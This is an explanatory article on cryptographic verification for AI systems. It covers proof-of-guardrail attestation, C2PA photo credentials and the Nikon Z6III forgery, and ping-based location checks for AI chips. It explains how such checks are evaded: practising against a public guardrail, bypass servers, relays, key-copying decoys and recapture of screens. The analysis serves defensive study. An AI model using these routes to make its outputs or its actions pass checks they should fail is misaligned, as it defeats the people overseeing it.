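# When a verification scheme certifies an input instead of the claim: AI chips, model weights, evaluations and watermarks

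## What a signed check proves and what it leaves open

Cryptographic verification uses hashes, digital signatures and related tools to check a statement about a file, a program or a device without taking anyone's word for it. In artificial intelligence, companies and researchers have built or proposed such checks for where a chip is, what software a server runs, which model weights a company has deployed, how a model scored on a safety test, and whether a picture came from a camera or a generator. The mathematics is mostly old and well studied, and problems tend to arise outside it. Every check works on the data that reach one place in a system, the measuring point, where a machine hashes, times, signs or scores them. The people who rely on the check usually care about something beyond that point, such as an event in front of a lens, how someone uses a chip, or how a model will behave next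 month. An adversary who controls what lies in between can deceive them without breaking the cryptography.

### The tools, in one example

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that combines most of the standard verification tools. A developer runs an AI agent, a program built on a language model that can use tools and reply to messages, and users talk to it over a chat service. The developer promises that every reply first passes a guardrail, a public filter that screens for harmful or false content. Users want to know that the guardrail ran, but they cannot inspect the server, and the developer does not want to publish the agent's private instructions.

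A hash is a short fingerprint of data that changes if the data change. The system hashes the guardrail program and the wrapper code that carries messages in and out of it. Since that code is public, any user can compute the fingerprint independently and compare it with the system's. When Jin and colleagues altered a line of the guardrail, the fingerprints did not match in any of the ten trials.

The holder of a private key uses it to compute a digital signature for a message. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and the check fails if the message has changed since it was signed. Here the hardware platform signs the fingerprint, so the developer cannot simply type in the correct one.

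A commitment is a published value, often a hash, that fixes data so that someone can reveal and check them later. The wrapper code creates one by hashing the user's question x together with the response r to give d = Hash(x, r), and the platform signs d alongside the program's fingerprint. If the developer edits the response on its way to the user, the signed d no longer matches the hash of the question and the edited response. Jin and colleagues tried such edits 100 times, and the check detected all of them.

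None of this would help if the developer could tamper with the machine and make it sign anything. The guardrail therefore runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area whose contents the machine's operator should not be able to read or alter. Jin and colleagues used the one that Amazon sells with its cloud servers. The private agent also runs inside the TEE, under the guardrail, which keeps the agent private.

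In remote attestation, hardware sends a signed report about its identity and the software loaded on it. The recipient often sends a nonce with the request, an unpredictable number that prevents an old report from being reused. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) lists three checks for the recipient: the signature must trace back to the chip manufacturer's certificate, the software's fingerprint must match a reference the recipient trusts, and the nonce must match the one just sent. A report that passes is evidence that a genuine TEE started up with the approved software.

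A zero-knowledge proof can provide similar assurance without special hardware. It proves that a computation was carried out correctly without revealing the secret inputs. In principle, the developer could prove that the guardrail and the hidden agent together turned x into r. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) distinguishes such proofs, which establish properties of a computation, from attestation, which establishes properties of a platform. Jin and colleagues call zero-knowledge proofs prohibitively expensive. Their TEE version slowed the guardrail and the responses by 25 to 38 percent, and a user could check a report in about five milliseconds. However, the server cost 18.5 times as much per hour as the small one that would otherwise have sufficed.

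### Who checks whom

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, sets out a common vocabulary for remote attestation. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, published it in January 2023 as RFC 9334. It names three main roles: an attester produces evidence about itself, a verifier appraises that evidence against a policy, and a relying party uses the verdict to make a decision, such as whether to release confidential data. Much of the literature calls the attester the prover, and *TrustMee* (2026) treats the two words as equivalent. In the guardrail example, the developer's TEE is the prover, and the user is both verifier and relying party.

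The verifier and the relying party are often different people. RFC 9334 describes a "passport" arrangement, in which the prover takes its evidence to a verifier, gets back a signed verdict, and shows it to whoever asks. In the "background-check" arrangement, the relying party receives the evidence and forwards it, unread, to a verifier. Either way, the relying party receives a verdict and may never learn how narrow the policy behind it was. The RFC also uses "Claim" for any item of information inside the evidence, such as a software version. A relying party usually has a much larger claim in mind, the statement they want to be true.

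The RFC divides the prover into a part that measures and a part that is measured. A Trusted Platform Module, a common security chip, doesn't collect measurements itself. Another component has to supply them, so the measuring part includes that component too. Birkholz and colleagues require that the measured part be unable to give false information to the measuring part, and that nobody be able to pass off evidence from a different, more trustworthy environment. Whoever builds the system is responsible for meeting these requirements.

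### The analog hole, in both directions

The usual name for a route around the cryptography, the "analog hole", comes from copy protection. Around 2000, film studios were encrypting DVDs, but customers still had to see and hear the film, and a camera or microphone can record whatever a screen shows or a loudspeaker plays. *Content Protection Status Report II* (2002), which the MPAA, the American film industry's trade association, wrote for the Senate, defined the analog hole as the conversion of protected digital content to analog form, where it loses its protection, and then back to an unprotected digital format.

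Four years later Chris Cookson, the chief technology officer of Warner Bros., explained to a Senate committee why this differed from breaking a code. He said the copyist uses "perfectly legitimate equipment hooked up in a perfectly legitimate manner" (Cookson, 2006, *Testimony of Chris Cookson*). The analog socket on a DVD player delivers the same signal whether a television or a recorder is connected. A capture card for a home computer then cost about $25 and came with a $25 rebate. The studios wanted a law requiring manufacturers to make such devices detect a mark in the picture and comply with it. Cookson put the cost at around one cent per device and conceded that the marks would not stop a determined pirate.

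The term "analog hole", which in copy protection refers to protected material getting out, is now used for pictures both in that sense and for false material getting in and being signed. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, maintains a standard for attaching a signed history to an image. *Origin Lens* (2026), a phone tool for checking these histories, applies the term to screenshots, which copy the picture but drop the history. False material getting in seems the more serious problem. *Signing Right Away* (Jang, 2025) points out that signing software can attest only that it received certain pixels, not that they came from the camera's sensor. Commercially available hardware can supply other pixels. Jang calls the result "garbage in, gospel out". A Nikon camera has already signed an AI-generated picture.

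A film recorded off a screen usually looks worse than the original, which somewhat deterred people from getting around copy protection this way. But a signature does not degrade, so it is exactly as valid on a fabricated picture as on a real one.

Jang's remedy is to have the sensor identify itself cryptographically and encrypt its output. This would protect the wire between sensor and processor, but it would not help with a staged scene. *Semantic Non-Assembly* (2026) acknowledges this limit in its own scheme, where staged content passes verification if it comes from an unmodified, registered camera.

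### From attested fact to claim

It helps to write the inference out. A valid check gives an attested fact, A. The relying party wants a claim, P. Getting from A to P takes a linking assumption, L, which is whatever else must be true for A to imply P. Since A and L together imply P,

Pr(P | A) ≥ Pr(L | A).

A signed check by itself guarantees no more confidence in the claim than the linking assumption, L, deserves. A longer key or a better signature algorithm makes the certified input, A, more certain but does not make L more likely to hold. The probability of L also has to be estimated among cases that pass the check. If someone gains from passing falsely, those cases will include ones they arranged, so an estimate based on honest users is likely to be too high. It is therefore useful to ask who controls L and how hard it would be for them to break it.

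In the guardrail example, A is roughly the statement that a genuine TEE, running the program with this fingerprint, returned response r to question x. If the user's claim is only that the declared guardrail ran, L has two parts. Amazon must measure the code honestly and protect its keys, and the wrapper code must have no flaw that would let the unmeasured agent get around the filter. This puts the user in a fairly good position, because to break L the developer has to find a bug in public code or subvert a very large cloud company.

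Suppose instead the claim is that the response is safe. A is unchanged, but L now includes the assumption that the guardrail catches unsafe responses, even when a developer is trying to get them through. Jin and colleagues tested one guardrail, Llama Guard 3, on a set of user conversations that weren't written to fool it specifically, and it caught 54 percent of the unsafe items. The guardrail also has to be public so that users can check its fingerprint, which lets a malicious developer practise against it in private for as long as they like. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that presents a valid proof alongside misleading advice, and they say that nobody should advertise the system as proof of safety.

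The check is still useful. Before it existed, the easiest way to cheat was to leave out the guardrail without telling anyone, which was easier for the developer than being honest. Now a developer who wants to cheat must at least defeat the guardrail. Whether that is enough depends on how hard the guardrail is to defeat, which the signature doesn't show.

Who controls L varies from one scheme to the next. With signed pictures, L may be the honesty of a person or firm. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study, warns that validated provenance does not prove that content is true, and that trust in the content ultimately depends on trust in the signer. With attested software, L may be an auditor's diligence. *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from the Trusted Computing Group, the industry body behind the Trusted Platform Module, concedes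 that a software hash is meaningful only when tied to something real, such as an audit, and that an opaque hash offers no meaningful protection where a state compels a cloud provider to install a compromised build. Sometimes no one controls L. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) notes that a model can answer an identical input differently from one run to the next, so proving an agent's identity does not guarantee how it will behave.

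### Four ways the link breaks

Linking assumptions fail in a handful of recurring ways. The guardrail example, with a little invention, can supply a case of each.

- False input: somebody feeds false material to an honest measuring point. A fact-checking guardrail searches the web, finds a page the developer planted there, and passes a false statement.
- Stand-in: another device or place answers for the right one. A genuine TEE in one building signs the report while the user's data go to an ordinary server in another.
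- Later change: the object changes after the check. The operator starts the approved software, collects the signed report, and then loads something else.
- Bypass: the relevant activity never passes the measuring point. Users who ask for proofs get guarded answers, and a second server with no guardrail answers everyone else.

A nonce stops the prover from replaying an old report, but it does little against a relay, in which the prover passes the fresh challenge to a different genuine device and returns that device's answer. Birkholz and colleagues observe that a nonce shows only that the signing came after the challenge. The signed values may date from start-up, long before the challenge, and the prover's state may change immediately after it generates the evidence. Tighter time limits leave less time for such changes but don't rule them out. Some researchers have therefore moved from checking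 what a machine loaded to checking what it does. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) proposes attesting whether an AI agent's observed actions fit the job it has permission to do.

Bypass is perhaps the most awkward of the four, because every report the verifier receives can be true. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) makes this point about signed image histories, where verification can show that a record has not changed since signing but cannot reveal events that nobody recorded. Similarly, signatures on individual answers can show that those answers went through the guardrail, but not that all answers did, unless there is a separate reason to think that none are missing from the signed set.

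The boundaries between these categories are not always clear. For example, fake pixels sent over the wire inside a camera are a false input if the measuring point is the signing chip, but a stand-in if it is the sensor. In practice, noticing that this route exists matters more than how it is classified.

All four leave the signature algorithm intact. *CA-less Mutual Co-Signing of Documents over a Unidirectional Visual Channel* (2026), which describes a scheme for two parties to sign a document with their own devices, separates the two kinds of problem. Its cryptographic assumptions are that nobody can find two inputs with the same hash, that nobody can forge a signature on a new message even after seeing signatures on messages of their choosing, and that the device's secure chip does not leak its key. Outside those assumptions, it lists a user who signs under duress and malware that has taken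 full control of the device. If a mathematical assumption failed, A would be in doubt for every system using that algorithm, and the remedy would be a new algorithm, which would not help someone signing under duress. Stolen attestation keys fall in between, because after a theft it is still true that the key signed, but the device may not have.

### The end-to-end argument

*End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) is an earlier and more general statement of the problem. Its main example is the careful transfer of a file from one computer's disk to another's. The disk may misread, the software may miscopy, memory may glitch, the network may drop or alter bits, and either machine may crash halfway. Even excellent error checking inside the network removes only one of these threats, so the transfer program needs its own check. The receiving computer reads the finished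 copy back from its disk, computes a checksum (a simple fingerprint for catching accidental errors), and sends it to be compared with the original's checksum. With this check in place, a more reliable network reduces the number of repeat attempts but doesn't make the outcome more correct.

They gave an example from their own institution, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A network there verified a checksum on every hop from one gateway computer to the next, so programmers assumed the network was reliable, but nothing protected the data inside a gateway. One gateway, which no one had attacked, developed a fault that swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes. Over time it corrupted source files of an operating system, and the owners had to repair them by hand from old printed listings. In the terms used above, A was that the bits survived each hop, P was that the file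 was intact, and L was that nothing altered the bits between hops.

Delivery receipts have the same flaw. The ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet, returned an acknowledgement whenever it delivered a message. This was of little use to applications, which needed confirmation that the recipient had acted on the message, and only the recipient's own program could send that.

Saltzer and colleagues still see value in intermediate checks. If a network loses one message in a hundred, a file of 100 messages arrives whole about 37 percent of the time, and a file of 1,000 messages about once in 23,000 attempts, so some error correction along the way is well worth having. They also call the argument a guideline, not an absolute rule, because applying it requires working out where the ends are. In a live telephone call, the ends are two people, who can ask each other to repeat a word. Someone listening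 to a recorded message can't ask, so accurate storage matters much more.

The ends are harder to locate in AI verification than in file transfer. Both ends of a file transfer are files, so a program can compare them. An archive can likewise use a hash to check whether a photograph has changed since it arrived. But a newspaper reader who wants to know whether the photograph shows something that happened needs more than a hash, because one end of that comparison is an event, and nobody has a checksum of it.

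## A camera that signed an AI-generated picture

Press agencies and camera makers have tried to certify pictures closer to the event by having the camera sign each one as it saves the file. A newspaper then no longer has to trust that nobody altered the picture on the photographer's laptop or the agency's servers, but it still has to trust whatever the camera did before signing. In September 2025 a photographer showed that a Nikon camera with a valid key would sign a picture that came from an AI image generator.

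### What a Content Credential contains

C2PA's public name for its signed history is a Content Credential, and its technical name is a manifest. C2PA (2025) describes three components. Assertions are statements about the file, such as when a camera took it or what an editor changed. A data structure ties the assertions to the signer, and a digital signature covers the whole. (C2PA calls the data structure a "claim", which has nothing to do with the relying party's claim, P.)

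Every credential must contain at least two assertions. One lists actions, such as "created" or "edited". The other, the hard binding, ties the credential to the picture, typically through a hash. When someone builds a picture out of older files, the credential can also list those files as "ingredients", along with the result of checking each file's credential. Social media platforms often strip credentials when they resize pictures, so C2PA also allows an invisible watermark that leads back to a stored copy of the credential. A watermark and a credential can contradict each other, however.

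The signing key belongs to the software or hardware that performed the operation, according to C2PA's explainer for general readers. For a new photograph, that means the camera. Nikon's *New Setup Menu Item*, a page of its online manual, tells users to load a certificate from a commercial issuer onto the camera. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular holder, and checking software looks for its issuer on a trust list, such as the one C2PA maintains. C2PA also runs a programme that assesses products against security requirements, and the certificate records the security level the product had reached at the time of issue.

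According to the manual, the camera records who took the picture, when, and with which camera. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Settings reference*, which documents widely used open-source C2PA software, lists standard labels for a picture's source and defines a digital capture as media "captured from a real-life source" with a camera or recorder. A camera maker that signs a picture with this label is also asserting that the picture was taken from real life.

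### How the Z6III came to sign a pug

On 27 August 2025, Nikon released firmware 2.00 for the Z6III, a camera that then cost about $2,700. The update introduced the Nikon Authenticity Service, aimed mainly at media organisations and creators who need "a high level of trustworthiness in their work". PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* notes that the feature was technically in beta, but any owner could use it.

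About a week later Adam Horshack, a photographer, found a way around it and described it in Nikon Rumors' *Major vulnerability in Nikon’s C2PA feature on the Z6 III*. The Z6III can blend several exposures into one picture, and it lets the user choose an existing raw file (unprocessed sensor data) as the first, even one from another Z6III. Horshack owned two Z6IIIs and had enabled credentials on only one. He used the other to photograph a graphic that read "Hacked by Horshack!", and the credentialed camera then blended that picture with an empty frame of its own. The result looked identical to the original picture but carried the credentialed camera's signature, and the Content Authenticity Initiative's public checking site accepted it.

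That picture had at least come from a camera. Horshack pointed out that the raw file didn't have to, and within weeks he had written software to put an ordinary digital image into Nikon's raw format and got his camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* stresses that this was an exact digital copy of the source image, not a photograph of a screen. The pug came out in two tones because Horshack hadn't yet had time to write a proper colour conversion, as he explained in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users that all C2PA certificates*. Besides the software, the demonstration required a second camera body.

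Horshack said explicitly that he had not compromised the cryptography. The attested fact, A, was that a key on a certified Z6III had signed this file and that the file had not changed since. The claim, P, was at least that this camera had taken this picture. The linking assumption, L, was that the camera signs only what its own sensor has recorded, and one menu option made that false. The camera's owner chooses what is on the memory card, so anyone with a credentialed Z6III could make L false.

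This is an ordinary software flaw with several plausible repairs. PetaPixel suggested that the camera refuse unsigned files when it combines exposures, and Horshack suggested that it stop signing multiple exposures. The camera could also list the added file as an ingredient, so that a careful viewer could at least see that part of the picture came from elsewhere. The encrypted link between sensor and processor that Jang proposes would not have been enough on its own, because the added pixels came from the memory card. Still, everything between the sensor and the signature is inside Nikon's product, so Nikon could in principle ensure that the claim "this camera took this picture" is true.

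### Revocation, and who checks for it

Nikon confirmed the problem on 4 September and had suspended the service by the next day, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon temporarily suspended the Nikon Authenticity Service*. The suspension kept new users from getting certificates, but a camera that already had one could keep signing as long as its owner did not connect it to Nikon's cloud service. Later in September, Nikon emailed registered users that it would invalidate every certificate issued since launch, and that the credentials on their existing pictures no longer counted as proof of provenance.

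Honest photographers therefore lost their credentials along with Horshack. A trusted timestamp can help preserve signatures made before a key was compromised, but the Z6III had the flaw from the first day of the service, so no cut-off date would have separated good signatures from bad. Horshack thought revocation was necessary because the forgeries would otherwise have kept passing verification even after a fix. He told PetaPixel that Nikon had done everything it could.

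Revoking a certificate only has an effect if the software that checks a picture also checks whether the certificate has been revoked, usually through a live query to its issuer. The standard C2PA software could make this query but did not do so by default, so checking sites that relied on the default kept accepting the forged files. When Horshack forced the query, his pictures correctly failed. According to heise online's *Photo news*, Nikon could switch off only its own checking service, and it did so for all its cameras. Horshack asked the developers of one of the main checking tools to have it make the query by default.

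In the current documentation, live queries are still off by default. The software can also read a status response stored inside the file, and C2PA recommends including one, but a camera in the field often has no connection to fetch one when it signs. A response stored on the day of signing also can't include a revocation made a month later. Encypher, another checking tool, makes no network requests and reads revocation only from responses inside the file. Designers have reasons to avoid live queries, which fail offline and let the certificate issuer see which signers' pictures people are looking at. But avoiding them means that many viewers will never find out if a maker withdraws its endorsement.

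The service does not seem to have resumed. It was still disabled on 25 August 2026, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more, Nikon Imaging Cloud will be enhanced* (2026). Nikon released firmware 2.01 for the Z6III in October 2026. The list of changes in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Z6III firmware update version 2.01 released* (2026) covers Bluetooth remotes, lens settings and exposure errors in burst shooting, but not credentials or the blending of stored files. Nikon may have fixed the flaw without listing it, but it is unlikely to have restarted the service without telling users, because they would need new certificates and Nikon had promised them an announcement.

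The practical damage was probably small, as heise online's columnist thinks, because few people use credentials yet. The columnist suggests that camera makers check one another's firmware for such gaps before release. Other makers have carried on with credentials. Canon (2026) announced a system for news organisations that would start that May in Europe, the Middle East and Africa with two camera models. It would sign pictures and issue certificates and trusted timestamps. Selling to news organisations may help as much as better firmware would, since a staff photographer who forges a picture could lose their job.

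### Photographing a screen

Even if Nikon closes the gap completely, someone could still display the pug on a good television and photograph it with a credentialed camera. The camera would be working as designed, and the credential would correctly record which camera took the picture, when it was taken, and that it hadn't been edited. If the claim is that the picture shows a real scene, L now includes the assumption that the lens was pointing at a scene and not at a picture of one. No firmware update can guarantee that, because the photographer controls where the lens points.

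People seem to be very bad at spotting such pictures. In *Scoop*, Liu, Farrukh and colleagues (2025) showed 43 students at their university 16 photographs each, half of them originals and half photographs of a large, high-quality television. The students knew that some were recaptures and had to say which. They were right 50.15 percent of the time, about what guessing would produce, and most said they had no confidence in their answers. Someone scrolling through the news would not be told to look for recaptures. The participants were young and from one university, but the general public seems unlikely to do much better.

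In one example from Liu and colleagues, the forger digitally removes a wallet from a photograph, displays the edited version on a television and photographs the screen. The forger needs a television and something to hold the phone. Liu and colleagues concede that this takes more effort than a purely digital fake, which software can produce in bulk. People have long used recapture to fool face-recognition systems with printed photographs. Before cameras began signing pictures, forgers had little reason to use it on the public because they could simply post the fake.

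### Evidence from the sensor

One countermeasure is to record depth at the moment the picture is taken, which could distinguish a flat television screen from a real street. Sony has pointed out that signing cameras can store autofocus data about the depth of objects in the frame, according to heise online's column, which gives no error rate. Such data might also have exposed the pug, provided the camera measured depth in the empty frame it actually shot.

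Liu and colleagues built and tested a detector of this kind, which compares two estimates of depth. One comes from a time-of-flight sensor, which many recent phones have and which measures distance with reflected light. The other comes from a machine-learning model that estimates how far away everything in the photograph appears to be. A flat surface alone is weak evidence, because walls and floors are flat too. But if the photograph appears to show a long street and the sensor measures a single surface two metres away, the detector marks that region as misleading.

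Liu and colleagues tested the tool on 78 recapture scenarios and 44 ordinary scenes. On an iPhone 14 Pro, its accuracy reached 94.81 percent, with false positives as low as 0.02 percent. On a Samsung Galaxy S20 Plus, which has a different type of depth sensor, accuracy was 74.03 percent and false positives were 17.78 percent. The iPhone's false-positive figure can't be a share of scenes, because one mistake among 44 would be more than 2 percent. It is probably a share of something smaller, such as regions of an image. If the Samsung rate did apply to whole photographs, and one signed photograph in a hundred were a recapture, about 24 of every 25 warnings would be false alarms. Liu and colleagues offer the tool as an aid that prompts viewers to look harder, and the Samsung figures would not support relying on it for much more.

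Liu and colleagues say that their detector fails against a 3D-printed model with the right shape, because the model gives the sensor the depth that the picture implies. A doctored contract on a screen also passes, because a contract is supposed to be flat. The phones' sensors reach only about eight metres, so a big enough screen placed further away is out of range, though it would be expensive.

Some detectors look for traces of a screen in the picture itself, but a forger with a copy of one can keep adjusting the displayed image until the recapture passes, much as a malicious developer can practise against a public guardrail. *Chimera* (Park, Vilesov and colleagues, 2025) produced digitally signed fake photographs that fooled both recapture detectors and deepfake detectors, which look for signs of AI generation.

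Infrared was another candidate, on the theory that a screen and a real scene look different to a second, infrared sensor. *Breaking Infrared Recapture Detection*, presented at a security workshop in August 2026, describes attacks on these two-sensor designs and proposes a replacement. The replacement uses the dual pixels that many phone sensors already have, each split into halves that see through slightly different parts of the lens. Together the halves produce a small stereo pair in visible light, from which software can estimate depth and compare it with the picture. In the researchers' experiments, this method caught every recapture and rejected no genuine image. That is better than Scoop's result, but it comes from the designers' own tests, and other people have had little time to attack the method. A solid model of the right shape should be a problem here too. The two views are also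 at most a lens's width apart, so they differ very little for distant objects, and a far-off skyline looks nearly flat whether or not it is real.

Location data would make forgery harder still, since the forger would have to travel to the supposed scene or imitate satellite signals. A determined forger can deceive each extra sensor, but doing so takes more work. Once Horshack had written the software, his method would have let one camera sign any number of AI images with almost no further effort, whereas deceiving a depth sensor may require building a physical object for each picture. A staged event still gets past all of these sensors, because the depth, infrared and location readings are genuine.

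### What the badge means

C2PA's supporters respond to cases like these by saying that a credential records a file's origin and edits but does not certify that its content is true. C2PA's explainer says that provenance information alone can't show whether content is "true, accurate or factual", and C2PA's 2025 paper makes no judgment about whether the provenance data are true either. A successful check establishes only that the record is well formed and untampered with, and that its signer is on a trust list.

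This answers the case of the photographed screen fairly well. The camera did take that picture, at that time, and nobody edited it afterwards. The defence is much weaker for the Z6III, because the record of origin was wrong in that case. It also fits poorly with the "real-life source" label, which describes more than a file's history.

The answer also depends on what viewers are told about credentials. The same explainer says that software should mark verified content with a badge or icon signalling that the file and its provenance are "authentic and intact". C2PA defines authenticity narrowly, as a set of facts that can be cryptographically shown not to have been tampered with, but hardly anyone who sees the badge will have read that definition. In one of the explainer's examples, a human rights organisation receives footage of police violence and verifies that it meets the standards for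 evidence, "for example, that it does not contain AI generated content". A valid credential can't establish that, since the AI-generated picture of the pug had one too.

Manufacturers and the trade press have gone further. Nikon introduces its service to the public with a commitment to protect news organisations and photographers from "AI-generated misinformation and fabricated images". In the headline of *Shooting on Nikon Z6III?*, No Film School told readers that the update "Safeguards Your Work From AI". Canon's announcement is more restrained and describes managing provenance records and verifying content history. A reader who took Nikon's description at face value would expect a signed picture not to be AI-generated, though it would take experiments to show how viewers interpret a badge.

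The heise online column makes a better argument for credentials. It says that photographing a monitor is not enough to undermine C2PA, because a picture's credibility depends on the complete record of who took it, where, when and with which device. A photograph of the American president that an unknown person took off a screen in some village has little credibility, signed or not. The same picture is much more credible if it comes from a well-known agency photographer outside the White House, and the signature helps to show that it came from that photographer.

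This seems right for agency work, but it means that most of the assurance about the scene comes from the photographer's reputation. The camera's signature protects the link between the two. C2PA's core specification leaves out personal identity, partly for privacy, and handles it through optional extensions. In the explainer's example, the human rights organisation protects the person who filmed the police by removing that person's details. Later viewers of the footage have to rely on the organisation's reputation instead.

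## Chips that report where they are but not who uses them

Location is the main thing the US government wants to verify about the chips that train and run AI models. Since 2022 it has restricted exports of the most advanced chips to China and some other countries, and smugglers have got around the restrictions on a large scale. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that they took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, with about as much computing power as one or two cutting-edge AI supercomputers. The figure is very uncertain because researchers have to extrapolate from the schemes investigators have detected. A chip often passes through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller on its way to the user, and any of them can divert it.

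Several proposals would have a chip help prove where it is. The claim, P, is then that the chip is in a country where it is allowed to be. Export controls also aim, more broadly, to keep companies in restricted countries from obtaining the computing power. A chip's location is good evidence for P but much weaker evidence that this broader aim is being met, because people can use a chip from anywhere with an internet connection.

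### Turning a delay into a distance

The leading method for locating a chip measures how long it takes to answer a message. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report by Brass and Aarne of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes how this could work using trusted servers, called landmarks, in known places. A landmark sends the chip a nonce, which the chip signs with a private key stored inside it and returns. The landmark checks the signature against the chip's public key on record and measures how long the exchange took.

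No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. The message has to go out and back, so if the round trip takes T milliseconds, the distance d between the landmark and whatever answered satisfies

d ≤ 300 × T / 2 = 150 × T kilometres.

A round trip of 1 ms therefore puts the chip at most 150 km away, because no signal can travel faster than light in a vacuum. Light in optical fibre travels at about 200 km per millisecond, which would reduce the limit to 100 km. This tighter limit is more useful but less safe, since it assumes that the operator has no faster route, such as a radio link.

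The round-trip time includes the time the chip spends signing. Not subtracting it is safe, because it only makes the chip look farther away. A landmark could subtract the expected signing time to get a tighter limit on the chip's distance, but then a chip that signed faster than expected could be outside the circle and still pass.

The chip's operator can delay a reply or route it indirectly, but cannot make it arrive before light could have made the trip. Added delay can therefore only widen the circle in which the chip might be. Timing also exposes a relay, which a nonce alone does not. If a device in Singapore relays the nonce from a landmark there to a chip in Shanghai, the signed answer comes back too late, because no network can carry it between the two cities within a millisecond.

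Many honest chips fail too. After some experiments with real ping times, IAPS thought that the light-speed limit might fail to confirm a nearby chip in more than half of cases. Internet traffic rarely takes the direct route. In one of the report's examples, a message from Moscow to New York travels 11,050 km, though the cities are only about 7,500 km apart. In another, the average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai takes about 356 ms, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far away. Light could go all the way around the Earth in half of 356 ms, so a measurement like that can't rule out any location on Earth.

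Landmarks therefore have to be close to the chips, especially near a border. Gdansk in Poland is about 100 km from the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad. To show that a chip in Gdansk is not in Kaliningrad, a landmark beside it would have to receive the chip's reply within about 0.67 ms. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy of location verification in practice at about 20 miles at best. That is enough to distinguish Singapore from Shanghai but not to identify a building.

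Some systems try to estimate the chip's position more precisely by combining delays from several landmarks with typical network speeds. An operator can distort this estimate much more easily than a light-speed limit. Delaying replies to only some landmarks moves the estimated position, and IAPS cites a 2010 study in which such attacks moved it by up to 1,000 km with a 74 percent chance of avoiding detection. Renting a private fibre line can also make replies arrive sooner than they would at typical network speeds. By the IAPS report's rough estimate, a line from Kaliningrad to Gdansk would cost between $7,800 and $117,000 a month, which anyone running a large cluster could afford. Neither method shrinks a light-speed limit, but taking over a landmark does, because the attacker can then report any reply time.

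Satellite positioning would be far more precise, but its signals often don't reach inside a data centre, and researchers have built equipment for about $200 that can fake them.

### A decoy with the right key

The attested fact, A, is that a device holding this chip's key answered this landmark within T milliseconds. Inferring the chip's location from A requires the linking assumption, L, to include that the key exists only inside that chip. If someone copies the key into another device, that device can stay in Singapore and answer every ping on time while the chip runs in Shanghai. The timing would be accurate and the signature valid, but the measurement would locate the device with the copied key instead of the chip.

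*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) starts from this threat. A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the type of chip that most AI systems run on. Nvidia, which designs most of the GPUs at issue, does not intend its key storage to resist advanced attacks by someone with physical access to the chip, which a smuggler has. Extracting a key would require laboratory equipment such as focused ion beams or laser scanning microscopes. That is beyond an ordinary reseller, but a state, or a company with a state's help, could probably do it.

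Tee and Happel propose to identify the chip by its physical quirks instead of a key. Their program makes the many small processors in a GPU, which can run in parallel, race to read and increase a shared counter. The order in which they reach it depends on tiny manufacturing differences, so a record of the order serves as a fingerprint. The program takes a seed, a number that determines which parts of the chip are used and how long each one waits. A different seed produces a different fingerprint.

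Before a chip is sold, its maker would run the program with many seeds and record the results. After the sale, a landmark would send the chip an unused seed, time the answer, and compare it with the record. The unused seed serves as a nonce, since an operator could not reply with answers saved from earlier checks.

They tested the idea on 24 Nvidia H200 GPUs rented through a cloud marketplace. They ran each chip ten times with each of two seeds, for a total of 480 runs. For each chip and seed, eight runs served as the record and two as the test. Software that picked the closest recorded fingerprint identified the right chip 98.8 percent of the time from one run. When it used the better match from a pair of runs, it was right every time, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 98.5 to 100 percent.

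These are good results for a first attempt, but 24 chips is very few. If the single-run error rate held for 100,000 GPUs, every round of checks would misidentify about 1,200 of them, and the rate would probably rise because a larger collection contains more near matches. Tee and Happel expect to need more runs per chip at that scale. They also say researchers still have to establish whether a fingerprint survives transport, restarts and changes in temperature, all of which chips go through on the way to an honest customer.

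Timing is a more serious problem. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, which the landmark has to subtract to estimate the distance. If the running time were predictable to within 1 percent, the remaining uncertainty would be 29 ms. In that time a signal could travel out and back over about 4,350 km at light speed, nearly the distance from Singapore to Beijing, or over 2,900 km in ordinary fibre. To place a chip within 100 km, the running time would have to be predictable to about 0.02 percent. Tee and Happel note that an operator might gain time by improving the program or by running the chip faster than its normal speed. Their experiments measured how well fingerprints identify chips, but did not measure how much the running time varies.

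Using a quick signed ping to measure distance and the slower fingerprint to establish identity doesn't help much. A decoy with a copied key could answer the ping and relay the seed to the real chip far away, which would have nearly three seconds to respond. The two measurements would need to be bound together, and no one seems to have demonstrated a fast enough way to do that. Still, a smuggler facing both checks would have to extract a key, keep a decoy running at the declared site, and interrupt the smuggled chip whenever a seed arrived, which is more work than shipping the chip and doing nothing further.

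All of this also assumes that nobody can calculate a chip's fingerprint without the chip. Tee and Happel cannot show that this is true of their program, and they suggest developing several programs and keeping some in reserve. Nvidia does not publish the details of how its GPUs work, so they developed theirs by trial and error, and Nvidia is much better placed than outsiders to test the program.

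### Pings, inspections and what they cost

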